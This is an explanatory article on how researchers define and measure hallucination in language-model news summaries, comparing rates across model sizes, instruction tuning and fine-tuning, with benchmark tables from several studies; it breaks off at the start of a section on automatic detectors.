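# Hallucination in news summaries: how rates differ with model size and fine-tuning

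## What counts as a hallucination in a news summary, and which models are compared

Automatic summarisation produces a short text that keeps the main points of a longer one, and researchers have long tested it on news articles. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, write fluent summaries, but some of these contain claims that the article contradicts or does not support. Researchers call such content a hallucination. Some models hallucinate a good deal more often than others. The difference may come from the model's size or training, but it may also come from how researchers count the errors.

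An invented news item is enough to show what there is to count:

> The Humber Bridge will close to lorries on Saturday night while engineers repair the road surface. Cars will still be able to cross. The operator expects to lift the restriction by 6am on Sunday.

Three models might summarise it like this:

- A: Lorries will be unable to use the Humber Bridge on Saturday night because of road repairs.
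- B: The Humber Bridge will close to all traffic on Saturday night for road repairs.
- C: The Humber Bridge, which opened in 1981, will close to lorries on Saturday night.

Summary A is factually consistent, or "faithful" as many papers call it, because a reader could infer every claim in it from the article alone. Summary B contains a hallucination because it contradicts the article, in which cars can still cross. Summary C also contains one because it adds a date that is correct but can't be inferred from the article.

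Research on summaries mostly checks a summary against its source text rather than against the world, so a true statement can count as a hallucination. In other writing about AI, the word often means a statement that is false in the world. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an article about a woman who fell from Peveril Point. A summary that replaced the name with "a cliff" would be inconsistent with the article, even though Peveril Point is a cliff, because the article does not contain that fact. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that called water odourless would be true, but it would be a hallucination because it contradicts the passage.

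### Intrinsic, extrinsic and harmless

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) count a summary as hallucinated if it contains any span of words that the document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count. They call a hallucination intrinsic when it misuses material from the article and extrinsic when it brings in material from elsewhere. Their example is a BBC report on Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One model called Sadiq Khan, the likely Labour rival, a "former London mayor". This error is intrinsic because the report mentions both Khan and the mayor's office, but the model combined them wrongly. Another model called the Conservative candidate Nigel, which is extrinsic. A third dated the election to 2016, which they call a factual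 hallucination because the year is correct but does not appear in the report. The journalist's own summary also gave that year.

Later authors changed these definitions. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define intrinsic hallucination as a contradiction of the source, which is narrower than misuse of its material. Bao and colleagues reserve "extrinsic" for additions that are neither supported nor true. They label true or sensible additions "benign" and doubtful cases "questionable". The bridge's opening date, which is extrinsic under the 2020 definition, is therefore benign under their 2024 definition.

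The choice of what to count as a hallucination changes both the published rates and the ranking of models. In FaithBench, 39% of the summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o contained a clearly unwanted hallucination. The figure rises to 52% when questionable cases are included and to 66% when benign ones are added. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rises from 49% to 62% and then to 84%, and the model drops from fourth place among ten to a tie for seventh. These are not everyday rates, because Bao and colleagues picked summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed.

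Researchers disagree on whether a summary should add true information that is not in the article. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions if they improve the summary, as when a sports report draws on knowledge of the game. Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, consider outside knowledge undesirable even when it is correct and relevant, though they grant that it is among the most benign kinds of hallucination. A strict rule that counts every addition as a hallucination is easier to apply, because a checker needs only the article. But it may bias comparisons against larger models, which store more facts about the world and so have more true material to add. A strict count could include these true additions along with misreadings of the article.

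### Rates per summary, per claim and per question

The most common measure is the hallucination rate, which here means the share of a model's summaries that contain at least one hallucination. Some researchers instead split each summary into small claims and report the share of claims that are wrong. Similar figures on these two measures can mean very different things. If a model gets a proportion *p* of its claims wrong, the errors are independent, and each summary contains *n* claims, then the share of summaries with at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For example, if 2% of claims are wrong and each summary contains five claims, about 10% of summaries contain an error (1 − 0.98^5).

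Treating errors as independent is a simplification. If 2% of claims are wrong, the share of five-claim summaries with at least one wrong claim can be anywhere from 2%, if every claim in the affected summaries is wrong, to 10%, if no summary has more than one wrong claim.

Summary length can reverse the ranking of two models when hallucination is measured by the share of summaries that contain an error. If one model gets 3% of its claims wrong and makes two claims per summary, about 6% of its summaries will contain an error. A model that gets only 2% of its claims wrong but makes five per summary will look worse, at about 10%.

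Per-question scores measure hallucination less directly. Gilhuly and Shahzad had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo write a few yes/no questions from each summary and answer them twice, once from the summary and once from the article. Their hallucination score is the share of questions that can be answered from the summary but not from the article. In the bridge example, "Did it open in 1981?" would count against summary C. The answer to "Can cars cross on Saturday night?" would be no according to summary B and yes according to the article. This mismatch lowers a separate consistency score but doesn't affect the hallucination score, so a summary could contradict its article on every point and still have a hallucination score of zero.

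Tam and colleagues give a model an article with two ready-made summaries, one consistent with the article and one not, and record how often it assigns the higher score to the consistent one. They correct the scores for length and for how probable each summary would be without the article. The open model BLOOM scored the consistent summary higher in 72.4% of pairs. Because the test does not count errors in summaries the model writes itself, this result does not mean that BLOOM would hallucinate in 27.6% of its own summaries.

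Even with the unit fixed, a study has to combine the judgements of several annotators. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) averaged the yes-or-no judgements of three annotators. *XL-Sum* (Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2021) used two and recorded unsupported information if either of them found any. If one annotator in three objects to a summary, it counts as a third of an error under averaging, but as a whole error if a single objection is enough.

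### The models and their sizes

A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. The models in these comparisons range from a few hundred million parameters to hundreds of billions or more.

The oldest group consists of fine-tuned summarisers, sequence-to-sequence models in which an encoder processes the article and a decoder generates the summary. *BART* (2019) introduced a model of the same name that first learns to restore damaged text, such as text with masked words or shuffled sentences. In *PEGASUS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) chose a training task closer to summarisation. They removed important sentences from web pages and news stories and trained the model to regenerate them from the remaining text. Both models are then fine-tuned on pairs of articles and summaries. Comparisons often include BRIO, another fine-tuned summariser,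 alongside them.

A base model has learned only to continue text, which can affect its summaries. In a benchmark of ten large models by Zhang and colleagues, the base version of GPT-3 summarised an article about an expensive handbag, wrongly called the bag the most expensive in the world, and then added a question about the article's main idea, as a school exercise might. Instruction tuning, which is further training on many different tasks phrased as requests, makes a model far more likely to do what the prompt asks.

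| Type | Examples | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned summarisers | BART-large, PEGASUS | 406 million, 568 million |
| Base models | GPT-3, OPT | 350 million to 175 billion |
| Small instruction-tuned models with open weights | Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | 3 to 8 billion |
| Larger instruction-tuned models with open weights | Falcon 40B, Llama 3.1 70B | 40 to 70 billion |
| Proprietary instruction-tuned models | GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o | undisclosed |

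The figure for BART comes from *Nonparametric Variational Regularisation of Pretrained Transformers* (2023). "Small" is relative. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) compares 19 small models with 70-billion-parameter models, and one of the best small models, with three billion parameters, is still about seven times the size of BART-large. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time and is usually proprietary. Models lose this label as better ones appear, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, once a frontier model, no longer is.

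The last row of the table makes any argument about model size difficult. In the 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers on what they disclose, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three others scored zero for information about the model, a category that includes its size. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, points out that without the parameter count, outsiders can't tell whether a closed model does better because of its methods, its training data or its scale.

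Outsiders therefore have to estimate model sizes. Nikolić derives lower bounds from how well a model predicts the next word of famous books such as *Alice in Wonderland*, since larger models memorise more of them. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asks models more than a thousand factual questions, many of them obscure, and compares their scores with those of 93 open-weight models of known size. The resulting estimates can be wrong by a factor of about three in either direction, so a model estimated at 600 billion parameters might have 200 billion or 1.8 trillion.

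Model sizes are uncertain in older studies too. The sizes that Zhang and colleagues list for the instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3 are inferred from the names in OpenAI's programming interface. Proprietary models are also not necessarily large. For most of the model families in FaithBench, Bao and colleagues deliberately chose the smallest version of the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

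### Three meanings of "fine-tuned"

Fine-tuning is any further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. In research on summaries, the term covers three procedures, which may affect hallucination differently.

Fine-tuning on a news dataset teaches a model to reproduce the reference summaries that come with the articles. The training objective rewards the model for assigning high probability to each word of the reference. As Maynez and colleagues point out, this does not necessarily reward faithfulness. If a reference contains a fact that its article lacks, the objective still rewards the model for generating that fact.

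Instruction tuning trains a model on a wide range of language tasks rewritten as prompts, rather than targeting a single summary style. Developers train the model on good responses or use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for outputs that score well.

Training for faithfulness means training a model with the explicit goal of avoiding hallucinations. Alansari and Luqman describe a family of such methods, in which developers change the architecture, training objective or fine-tuning procedure to make a model more factual.

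Some models have had both news fine-tuning and instruction tuning. T0 and FLAN-T5 are instruction-tuned, but Tam and colleagues note that their training tasks included two of the standard news datasets, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. A comparison that puts these models in only one category will misattribute some of their behaviour. Outsiders cannot rule out the same overlap in proprietary models whose training data is undisclosed. A fine-tuned summariser may also be used on articles unlike those it was trained on. Gilhuly and Shahzad, for example, used BBC articles to test a version of BART trained on CNN and Daily Mail stories.

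### Where the reference summaries come from

In all three main datasets, journalists wrote the reference summaries for website readers, not as training material.

The CNN/DailyMail dataset began as a reading test. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) collected about 93,000 CNN and 220,000 Daily Mail articles, along with the bullet points that both publishers print beside their stories. They blanked out one name at a time in the bullets and asked models to fill the gap from the article. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) put the bullets back in their original order and treated them as a summary. The articles average 766 words, and the summaries average 53 words in three or four sentences. The summaries can read oddly because the bullets weren't written to form a paragraph.

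Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum specifically for summarisation, from 226,711 BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017. A BBC story often opens with a sentence that sums it up, usually written by the story's author. Narayan and colleagues used that sentence as the summary and the rest of the story as the article. The summaries average 23 words and the articles 431. A journalist who gives someone's full name in the opening sentence may use only the surname afterwards, so the first name appears in the summary but not in the article. Many reference summaries are unsupported by their articles in this or some other way.

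XL-Sum also comes from the BBC. It covers 44 languages and has 301,444 article-summary pairs in English. Hasan and colleagues found that the first line of a page often held the author's name or a date, so they used the bold paragraph near the top as the summary. In that paragraph, the author gives the main story in one or two sentences.

The datasets differ most in how much their summaries copy from the article. An extractive summary uses text lifted from the article, and an abstractive one puts the content into new words. The share of a summary's word pairs that never occur in the article is about 54% in the CNN and Daily Mail bullets, 83% in XSum and, by Hasan and colleagues' count, 81% in the English part of XL-Sum. Rewording gives a model more chances to make mistakes, and Alansari and Luqman describe abstractive summaries as more prone to hallucination. A model can therefore lower its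 hallucination rate just by copying more.

A summary made entirely of text from the article can still be inconsistent with it. For example, a sentence that begins with "he" can describe the wrong man if the sentence before it is left out. For the CNN/DailyMail half of their benchmark, Tam and colleagues used inconsistent summaries of this kind, taking 457 usable pairs from the output of 15 extractive models.

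## What human readers found when they compared the models

Zhang and colleagues had one pool of people rate fine-tuned summarisers, base models and instruction-tuned models on the same articles, so the three types can be compared directly. However, the models date from 2022 or earlier.

### Ratings of whole summaries

The study covered 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 100 from XSum, with summaries from ten large language models, from PEGASUS and BRIO, and from the datasets themselves. The prompt specified three sentences for a CNN/DailyMail article and one for an XSum article. Thirty US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated the summaries. Three workers independently marked each summary as faithful or not and scored its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. A faithfulness score of 0.97 means that 97% of the votes were for "faithful".

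All ten language models received prompts containing five example articles with summaries. Six of them also received prompts without examples: three base versions of GPT-3 and three instruction-tuned versions called Ada, Curie and Davinci. PEGASUS and BRIO needed no examples because each had already been fine-tuned on the relevant dataset.

| Model | CNN/DailyMail, no examples | CNN/DailyMail, five examples | XSum, no examples | XSum, five examples |
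|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.26 | – |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Instruct Ada, 350 million* | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Instruct Curie, 6.7 billion* | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Instruct Davinci, 175 billion* | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Anthropic-LM, 52 billion | – | 0.94 | – | 0.70 |
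| Cohere XL, 52.4 billion | – | 0.99 | – | 0.63 |
| GLM, 130 billion | – | 0.94 | – | 0.74 |
| OPT, 175 billion | – | 0.96 | – | 0.67 |
| PEGASUS (fine-tuned) | 0.97 | – | 0.57 | – |
| BRIO (fine-tuned) | 0.94 | – | 0.58 | – |
| Reference summaries | 0.84 | – | 0.37 | – |

*Size inferred from the product name.

On XSum, the fine-tuned summarisers scored far lower for faithfulness than the best instruction-tuned models. PEGASUS scored 0.57 and BRIO 0.58, against 0.97 for Instruct Davinci. Raters still gave PEGASUS 4.73 out of 5 for coherence and BRIO 4.68, both higher than Instruct Davinci's 4.41. The reference summaries, which PEGASUS and BRIO were trained on, had the second-lowest faithfulness score, at 0.37.

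On CNN/DailyMail, the same types of model scored nearly the same, with Davinci at 0.99, PEGASUS at 0.97 and BRIO at 0.94. XSum's articles can't fully explain the difference, since Davinci summarised them almost without error. PEGASUS and BRIO, however, had learned to imitate a different set of summaries for each dataset. Zhang and colleagues blame the poor reference summaries for the fine-tuned models' low scores and warn that their results may underestimate what fine-tuning could achieve with better references.

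With only 100 articles per dataset, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. If a share *p* of a model's summaries is faithful, an estimate from *n* articles has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% margin of error is about twice that. With 100 articles, the margin is about 10 percentage points either way for a score of 0.57 and about 3 points for a score of 0.97.

The 40-point gap between Davinci and PEGASUS on XSum has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is far too large to be chance. On CNN/DailyMail, the gap is 2 points and the margin is 4, so the difference could be chance. About 3 of 300 votes there went against Davinci and about 9 of 300 against PEGASUS. Shrinking the margin to 2 points would take roughly 375 articles.

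These margins are probably a little too wide. The formula treats each summary as either right or wrong, but each score is an average of three votes, which varies less. All the models also summarised the same articles, which makes the differences between them more reliable. Zhang and colleagues accounted for this in their own significance test.

Disagreement between raters also makes the scores uncertain. Two raters gave the same verdict on faithfulness 75% of the time on average, less often than on coherence or relevance. They can't have disagreed much about the best systems, because when 97% of votes are favourable, a pair of raters can differ on at most about 6% of summaries. Most of the disagreement must therefore concern weaker summaries, so a score such as 0.57 is less certain than its sampling error suggests.

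### Instruction tuning or size?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning, not model size, is the key to summarising without examples. Instruct Ada, with an inferred 350 million parameters, scored 0.88 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.81 on XSum, while base GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 0.76 and 0.80. PEGASUS has 568 million parameters, more than Instruct Ada, but scored 24 points lower on XSum, so small size doesn't explain its poor result there.

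But size did make a difference among the instruction-tuned models. From Ada (350 million parameters) to Curie (6.7 billion) to Davinci (175 billion), faithfulness rose from 0.88 to 0.97 to 0.99 on CNN/DailyMail and from 0.81 to 0.96 to 0.97 on XSum. Almost all of the gain came between Ada and Curie, where faithfulness rose 9 points on CNN/DailyMail, with a margin of error of about 7, and 15 points on XSum, with a margin of about 9. Davinci scored only one or two points higher than Curie, which could be chance. The scale may also have limited the gain, since a model at 0.97 has very little room to improve.

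The results with five examples help separate the effects of model size and instruction tuning. Without examples, the base models often wrote irrelevant text instead of a summary, which lowered their scores but had little to do with misreading the article. The examples showed them what to do. On CNN/DailyMail, the three base models then scored 0.86, 0.97 and 0.99 in order of size, and the three instruction-tuned models scored 0.84, 0.96 and 0.98. The two kinds of model differ by at most 0.02 at each size, while the middle-sized models score 0.11 or 0.12 higher than the smallest. On this dataset, instruction tuning seems mainly to have got the models to do the task, and size seems to have made them more accurate at it.

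The benefit of instruction tuning appeared larger on XSum. With five examples, the instruction-tuned models stayed 8 to 10 points ahead of base models of the same size on faithfulness. However, the examples lowered faithfulness for every instruction-tuned model, probably because they came from XSum's unreliable references, so these scores are a weaker guide to how the models behave when simply asked for a summary.

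The comparison by size is also flawed, because the sizes are only inferred and Davinci was a second version while Ada and Curie were first versions. Any difference between Curie and Davinci could therefore come from newer training as well as from size. Zhang and colleagues suggest three reasons instruction tuning might help: better summaries in the training data, learning from people's preferences between outputs, and practice on many different tasks. Their experiment can't separate these, because OpenAI's training details are unknown.

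Copying may account for some of Davinci's high score. Zhang and colleagues paid six freelance writers to summarise 100 of the articles in about 50 words each and compared the results with Davinci summaries of similar length. In Davinci's summaries, 92% of the words also appeared in the article, compared with 81% in the writers' summaries. The average stretch of copied text, by their measure, was 12.1 words for Davinci and 2.07 for the writers. In ten pairs they examined by hand, Davinci sometimes copied a whole sentence, but the writers never did.

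The raters gave a sample of 100 freelance summaries a faithfulness score of 0.93, slightly below the 0.98 that Davinci averaged across the two datasets in the main test. The difference is within sampling error. A summary that rewords more also has more chances to be wrong, or to look wrong to a rater checking quickly, so it would be odd to conclude that Davinci understood the articles better than professional writers did.

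### Which summaries readers preferred

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, asked readers to choose between whole summaries. They compared the same generation of instruction-tuned GPT-3 with BRIO and with T0, which is also instruction-tuned. To make sure no model had seen the articles in training, they collected 100 CNN stories and 100 BBC stories published between March and June 2022. Sixty people rated each set, three per article. Each rater picked the best and worst of the three summaries and explained the choice. The percentages below show how often a majority of raters picked each model.

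| Articles | BRIO best / worst | T0 best / worst | GPT-3 best / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 36% / 24% | 8% / 67% | 58% / 9% |
| BBC | 20% / 56% | 30% / 29% | 57% / 15% |

Raters clearly preferred GPT-3 overall on both sets, but they often disagreed. All three agreed it was best for fewer than 30% of articles, and at least one chose BRIO as best for more than 60% of the CNN articles.

These votes measure preference, which depends on more than faithfulness. Goyal and colleagues told raters to check the facts and mark down summaries that got them wrong, but otherwise let them decide what made a summary good. In their written explanations, raters who put BRIO last on the BBC articles often said that its summary was misleading or incorrect. On the CNN articles, raters usually complained that T0's summaries were too short or full of irrelevant detail. This pattern fits the faithfulness ratings,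 in which BRIO did well on CNN/DailyMail and badly on XSum.

T0 and BRIO were both trained on XSum's reference summaries, but raters ranked T0 last for only 29% of BBC articles, against 56% for BRIO. Goyal and colleagues suggest that T0's training on many other tasks offset the harmful effect of XSum, but the two models also differ in other ways that could explain the gap.

BRIO also had a handicap on the BBC stories because XSum's articles lack their opening sentence, so the XSum version of BRIO had never learned to summarise a complete story. On about 30% of the BBC articles it produced very poor text, such as "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus". Goyal and colleagues replaced this output with one of BRIO's lower-ranked candidates where they could. Otherwise they deleted the article's first sentence and ran the model again, which they note often led to factual errors. Anyone who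 used this version of BRIO on real news would have had the same problem, but it comes from how XSum was built and need not affect every fine-tuned model.

GPT-3 again copied more from the BBC articles than the other models did. About 42% of the word pairs in its summaries did not occur in the article, compared with 61% for BRIO and 67% for T0. The gap was smaller on the CNN articles, at 41% for GPT-3, 36% for BRIO and 45% for T0. Readers complained most about factual errors by BRIO, the fine-tuned model, on the BBC articles, where it also reworded most.

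Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, repeated the comparison with newer models and drew the stronger conclusion that most conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five summarisation tasks. The fine-tuned competitors were BART and T5, another sequence-to-sequence model, for single news articles, and PEGASUS and BART for several articles at once. For each task, two graduate students compared every pair of summaries for each of 50 recently published items. The students preferred the GPT models' summaries to both the fine-tuned models' summaries and the human-written references on all five tasks.

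A second experiment counted hallucinations, but only in the references and in GPT-4's summaries. For single articles, annotators found 8 in GPT-4's 50 summaries and 13 in the 50 references. For groups of articles, they found 5 in GPT-4's summaries and 62 in the references, and nearly three quarters of those 62 were extrinsic. The difference for single articles is small enough to be chance, but the difference for groups is not.

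Pu and colleagues found that readers preferred GPT-4's summaries to those of fine-tuned models, and that GPT-4 strayed less from the source than the reference summaries did for groups of articles. They also describe the GPT summaries as more factual than those of the fine-tuned models, but they did not count errors in the output of BART, T5 or PEGASUS, so their experiment gives no hallucination rate for any fine-tuned model.

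### Marking individual errors

A rater who judges a summary as a whole may miss an error that someone looking for errors would find. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to mark the exact words in each response that the source did not support. The dataset has nearly 18,000 responses from six chat models on three tasks. For the news task, the models summarised 943 articles, two thirds from CNN/DailyMail and the rest from recent news.

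Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field independently checked each response for hallucinations, and a third reviewed cases where they differed considerably. The first two agreed on whether a response contained a hallucination 91.8% of the time, and on exactly which words were hallucinated 78.8% of the time.

| Model | Summaries with a hallucination | Hallucination rate | Marked errors per 100 words | Marked errors | Of these, possibly true |
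|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 54 | 5.7% | 0.05 | 60 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 74 | 7.8% | 0.08 | 80 | 10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 212 | 22.5% | 0.26 | 245 | 27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 295 | 31.3% | 0.41 | 342 | 28 |
| Llama 2 7B | 434 | 46.0% | 0.58 | 517 | 44 |
| Mistral 7B | 617 | 65.4% | 0.86 | 828 | 52 |

The two OpenAI models have far lower error rates than the open-weight ones. The 2.1-point difference between the two OpenAI models is within the margin of error of about 2.3 points, so their order doesn't mean much. The ranking is the same when errors are counted per 100 words, so the OpenAI models did not get their low rates by writing less.

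Within the Llama 2 family, the hallucination rate fell from 46% to 31% to 22% as size rose from 7 billion to 13 billion to 70 billion parameters. Both drops are well outside the margin of error for a sample of 943 articles. The benefit of size might be larger than measured, because Niu and colleagues ran the 70-billion-parameter model in a compressed form that stores each parameter in four bits, which can make a model less accurate.

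Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B are both instruction-tuned chat models with about the same number of parameters, but their hallucination rates are 19 points apart. That is nearly as large as the 24-point gap between the smallest and largest Llama models, so differences in training that the label "instruction-tuned" doesn't specify matter about as much as a tenfold increase in size.

A strict count may penalise large models for adding true facts. Niu and colleagues counted such additions as hallucinations but marked them separately, so their effect can be checked. They made up 23% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's errors and 13% of GPT-4's, compared with 6% to 11% for the open-weight models. The strict count therefore does penalise the GPT models proportionally more, but only by very few errors. Without these additions, GPT-3.5-Turbo has 46 errors, GPT-4 has 70, Llama 2 70B has 218 and Mistral 7B has 776, and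 the ranking does not change.

The prompt may have encouraged the models to add information that was not in the article. It asked for a summary of the news within a certain number of words but, unlike the prompts for the other two tasks, did not tell the models to keep to the article. Longer articles also led to more errors, with 0.29 per summary for the shortest third of articles and 0.44 for the longest third. Errors tended to come towards the end of a summary.

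Such rankings may not hold for other material. In *UniSumEval* (2024), another benchmark in which people annotated summaries in detail, the best summariser changed with the domain, type and length of the input text.

### Why marking errors gives higher rates

Niu and colleagues found a hallucination in 31% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries they collected, whereas in the earlier ratings most models had at least 94% of votes in their favour on the same dataset. Differences between the models explain some of this gap, but even GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of 5.7% is well above the 1% of votes against Instruct Davinci.

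Length is one likely cause, because a longer summary has more places for an error. The CNN/DailyMail summaries in RAGTruth average 124 words. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, an instruction-tuned GPT-3 model asked for three sentences wrote about 68, just over half as many.

The other likely cause is the raters. Under the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether people who give one verdict per summary actually follow this rule. They had five open-weight language models judge each sentence separately, then combined the sentence scores in two ways. The minimum applies the strict rule, so a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence scores 0, while the mean gives partial credit, so the same summary scores 0.67. If people followed the rule, their verdicts should match the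 minimum better than the mean.

The mean matched human verdicts better for all five judges on two of the four collections, and for three of the five on the other two. The researchers then looked at summaries that people had called faithful but in which every judge had flagged a sentence. These made up 2% of the faithful summaries in a collection based on CNN/DailyMail, 14% in HaluEval, which also uses CNN/DailyMail material, and 40% in a collection of summaries from other sources. An annotator checked a sample of the flagged sentences and found that at least half in each collection were real errors, including 24 out of 27 in HaluEval.

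This could help explain why the systems looked so similar on CNN/DailyMail and so different on XSum. A rater can forgive one wrong sentence in a summary of three, but an XSum summary has only one sentence. Judging by the 2% figure, the effect on CNN/DailyMail may be modest, though Zhang, Feng and Zhou caution against concluding much from a weak signal. When they simulated that collection with 60% of verdicts following the lenient rule, the correlations with the mean and the minimum still differed by only 0.03.

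### FaithBench and its difficult passages

FaithBench also relies on marked errors, but its rates are much higher still. The final version, published in 2025, contains 75 passages, each summarized by ten models. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked and labeled the doubtful words. Two or three of them worked on each summary.

Bao and colleagues gave the annotators examples of each label. If a passage says only "President Biden", a summary that calls him Joe Biden contains a benign hallucination. If the passage says a train was 2 hours and 45 minutes late, "almost 3 hours" is questionable. If the passage says people once believed that the Earth was flat, a summary that says the Earth was flat contains an unwanted hallucination. Each summary gets the most severe label that any annotator gave to any part of it. The table gives the resulting rates, which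 differ by about a point from those in the 2024 preprint.

| Model | Unwanted | Unwanted or questionable | Any hallucination, including benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 53% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44% | 53% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 55% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 61% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 67% | 77% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56% | 64% | 69% |
| Phi-3-mini | 65% | 75% | 80% |
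| Command-R | 68% | 84% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 69% | 77% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 79% | 85% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was tested in both FaithBench and RAGTruth. It hallucinated in 61% of its FaithBench summaries by the broadest count, which is the closest to RAGTruth's, and in 5.7% of its RAGTruth summaries. Most of this difference probably comes from how Bao and colleagues chose the passages for FaithBench.

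They began with a larger set of passages that already had summaries from dozens of models, and ran five automatic detectors on the summaries. They kept only the passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries, to save the annotators' time for cases that software could not settle. But most ordinary summaries are plainly consistent with their source and pass every detector, so the selection leaves them out.

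For example, suppose that 50 out of 1,000 summaries contain a hallucination, and that detectors disagree on 30 of these 50 but on only 38 of the other 950. The disputed set then has 68 summaries, of which 30, or 44%, contain a hallucination, compared with 5% of all 1,000. Bao and colleagues selected whole passages rather than single summaries, so their case is a little more complicated, but the rates rise for the same reason.

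Some of the passages were also misleading. One joined a sentence about "Hourglass", a song by the duo Disclosure, to a sentence about an album of the same name by James Taylor, and GPT-4o wrote that the song was on Taylor's album. About 37% of the passages in the larger set came from two fact-checking datasets, FEVER and VitaminC, rather than from news articles.

FaithBench is therefore more useful for comparing models on hard cases than for estimating how often they fail. Even the comparison is rough, because with 75 passages a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points. The top few models are hard to tell apart, but the gap between GPT-4o at 40% and Qwen2.5 7B at 73% is large enough to trust. Bao and colleagues included two sizes of Llama 3.1 to look at the effect of size. The larger one did better on all three counts, but only slightly on unwanted hallucinations, which appeared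 in 36 of its summaries and 40 of the smaller model's.

When the annotators first worked alone, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After discussion, it reached 0.749 for distinguishing unwanted hallucinations from consistent summaries, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. These specialists needed to talk before they could agree, so crowd workers' quick verdicts on similar cases deserve some caution.

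### Frontier models in 2026

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested five leading models of early 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the open-weight models Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. Their main result was that human raters found the human-written references more faithful than the summaries of all five models. This result, like the paper's title, is a reply to Pu and colleagues.

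The study covers five kinds of text, and its news part uses DiverseSumm, in which each summary combines several articles about one event. For each of 200 cases, three crowd workers saw the reference and the five model summaries side by side, unlabelled, and rated each summary from 1 to 5 for faithfulness. Workers had to pass a test of agreement with experts, and 167 of 787 candidates did.

On a subset of 24 news cases, the references scored 0.32 points higher for faithfulness than the average of the models. The gap was 0.38 when newly recruited writers summarised the same cases, so that no model could have seen their summaries in training. Across all five kinds of text, the references scored higher for faithfulness than every model, and the differences were statistically significant. A gap in points can't be converted into a hallucination rate, and raters may give the same score to a summary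 with one serious error as to one with several small ones.

The researchers also excluded raters whose scores differed too much from the others'. This removes careless work, but it also means the remaining raters agree more than an ordinary group of readers would.

Liu and colleagues compared the models on news using only automatic scores, which measure the average share of a summary's claims that the source articles support. The reference summaries scored 0.816, GPT-5.4 0.763, Claude 0.758, Qwen 0.753, Gemini 0.745 and Kimi 0.737. The open-weight models were within a few points of the proprietary ones, a much smaller gap than between Llama 2 and GPT-4 in RAGTruth. GPT-5.4 also checked the claims, which may have raised its own score.

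The opposite verdicts on human writers probably reflect differences in the references more than in the models. Pu and colleagues found 62 hallucinations in 50 references for groups of news articles, most of which added information from outside the articles. Liu and colleagues argue that writers often add such context deliberately and that a strict check against the source is unfair to them. On DiverseSumm, however, the references did better than the models even under that strict check. Those references seem to have stayed closer to their articles than the ones GPT-4 beat in 2023.

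## How accurate automatic hallucination detectors are

Even RAGTruth, the largest set of human-marked errors described so far, covers only six models. Comparing dozens of models, or repeating a test each time a new one comes out, requires software that checks summaries automatically. This software makes more mistakes on some models' summaries than on others', which can look like a difference in how often the models hallucinate.

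### Word overlap with a reference summary

ROUGE, long the standard measure in research on summaries, is based on the words a summary shares with a reference summary, without using the article. One version, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both summaries in the same order, with gaps allowed. The length of this sequence is divided by the length of each summary, and the two fractions are combined into a score between 0 and 1.

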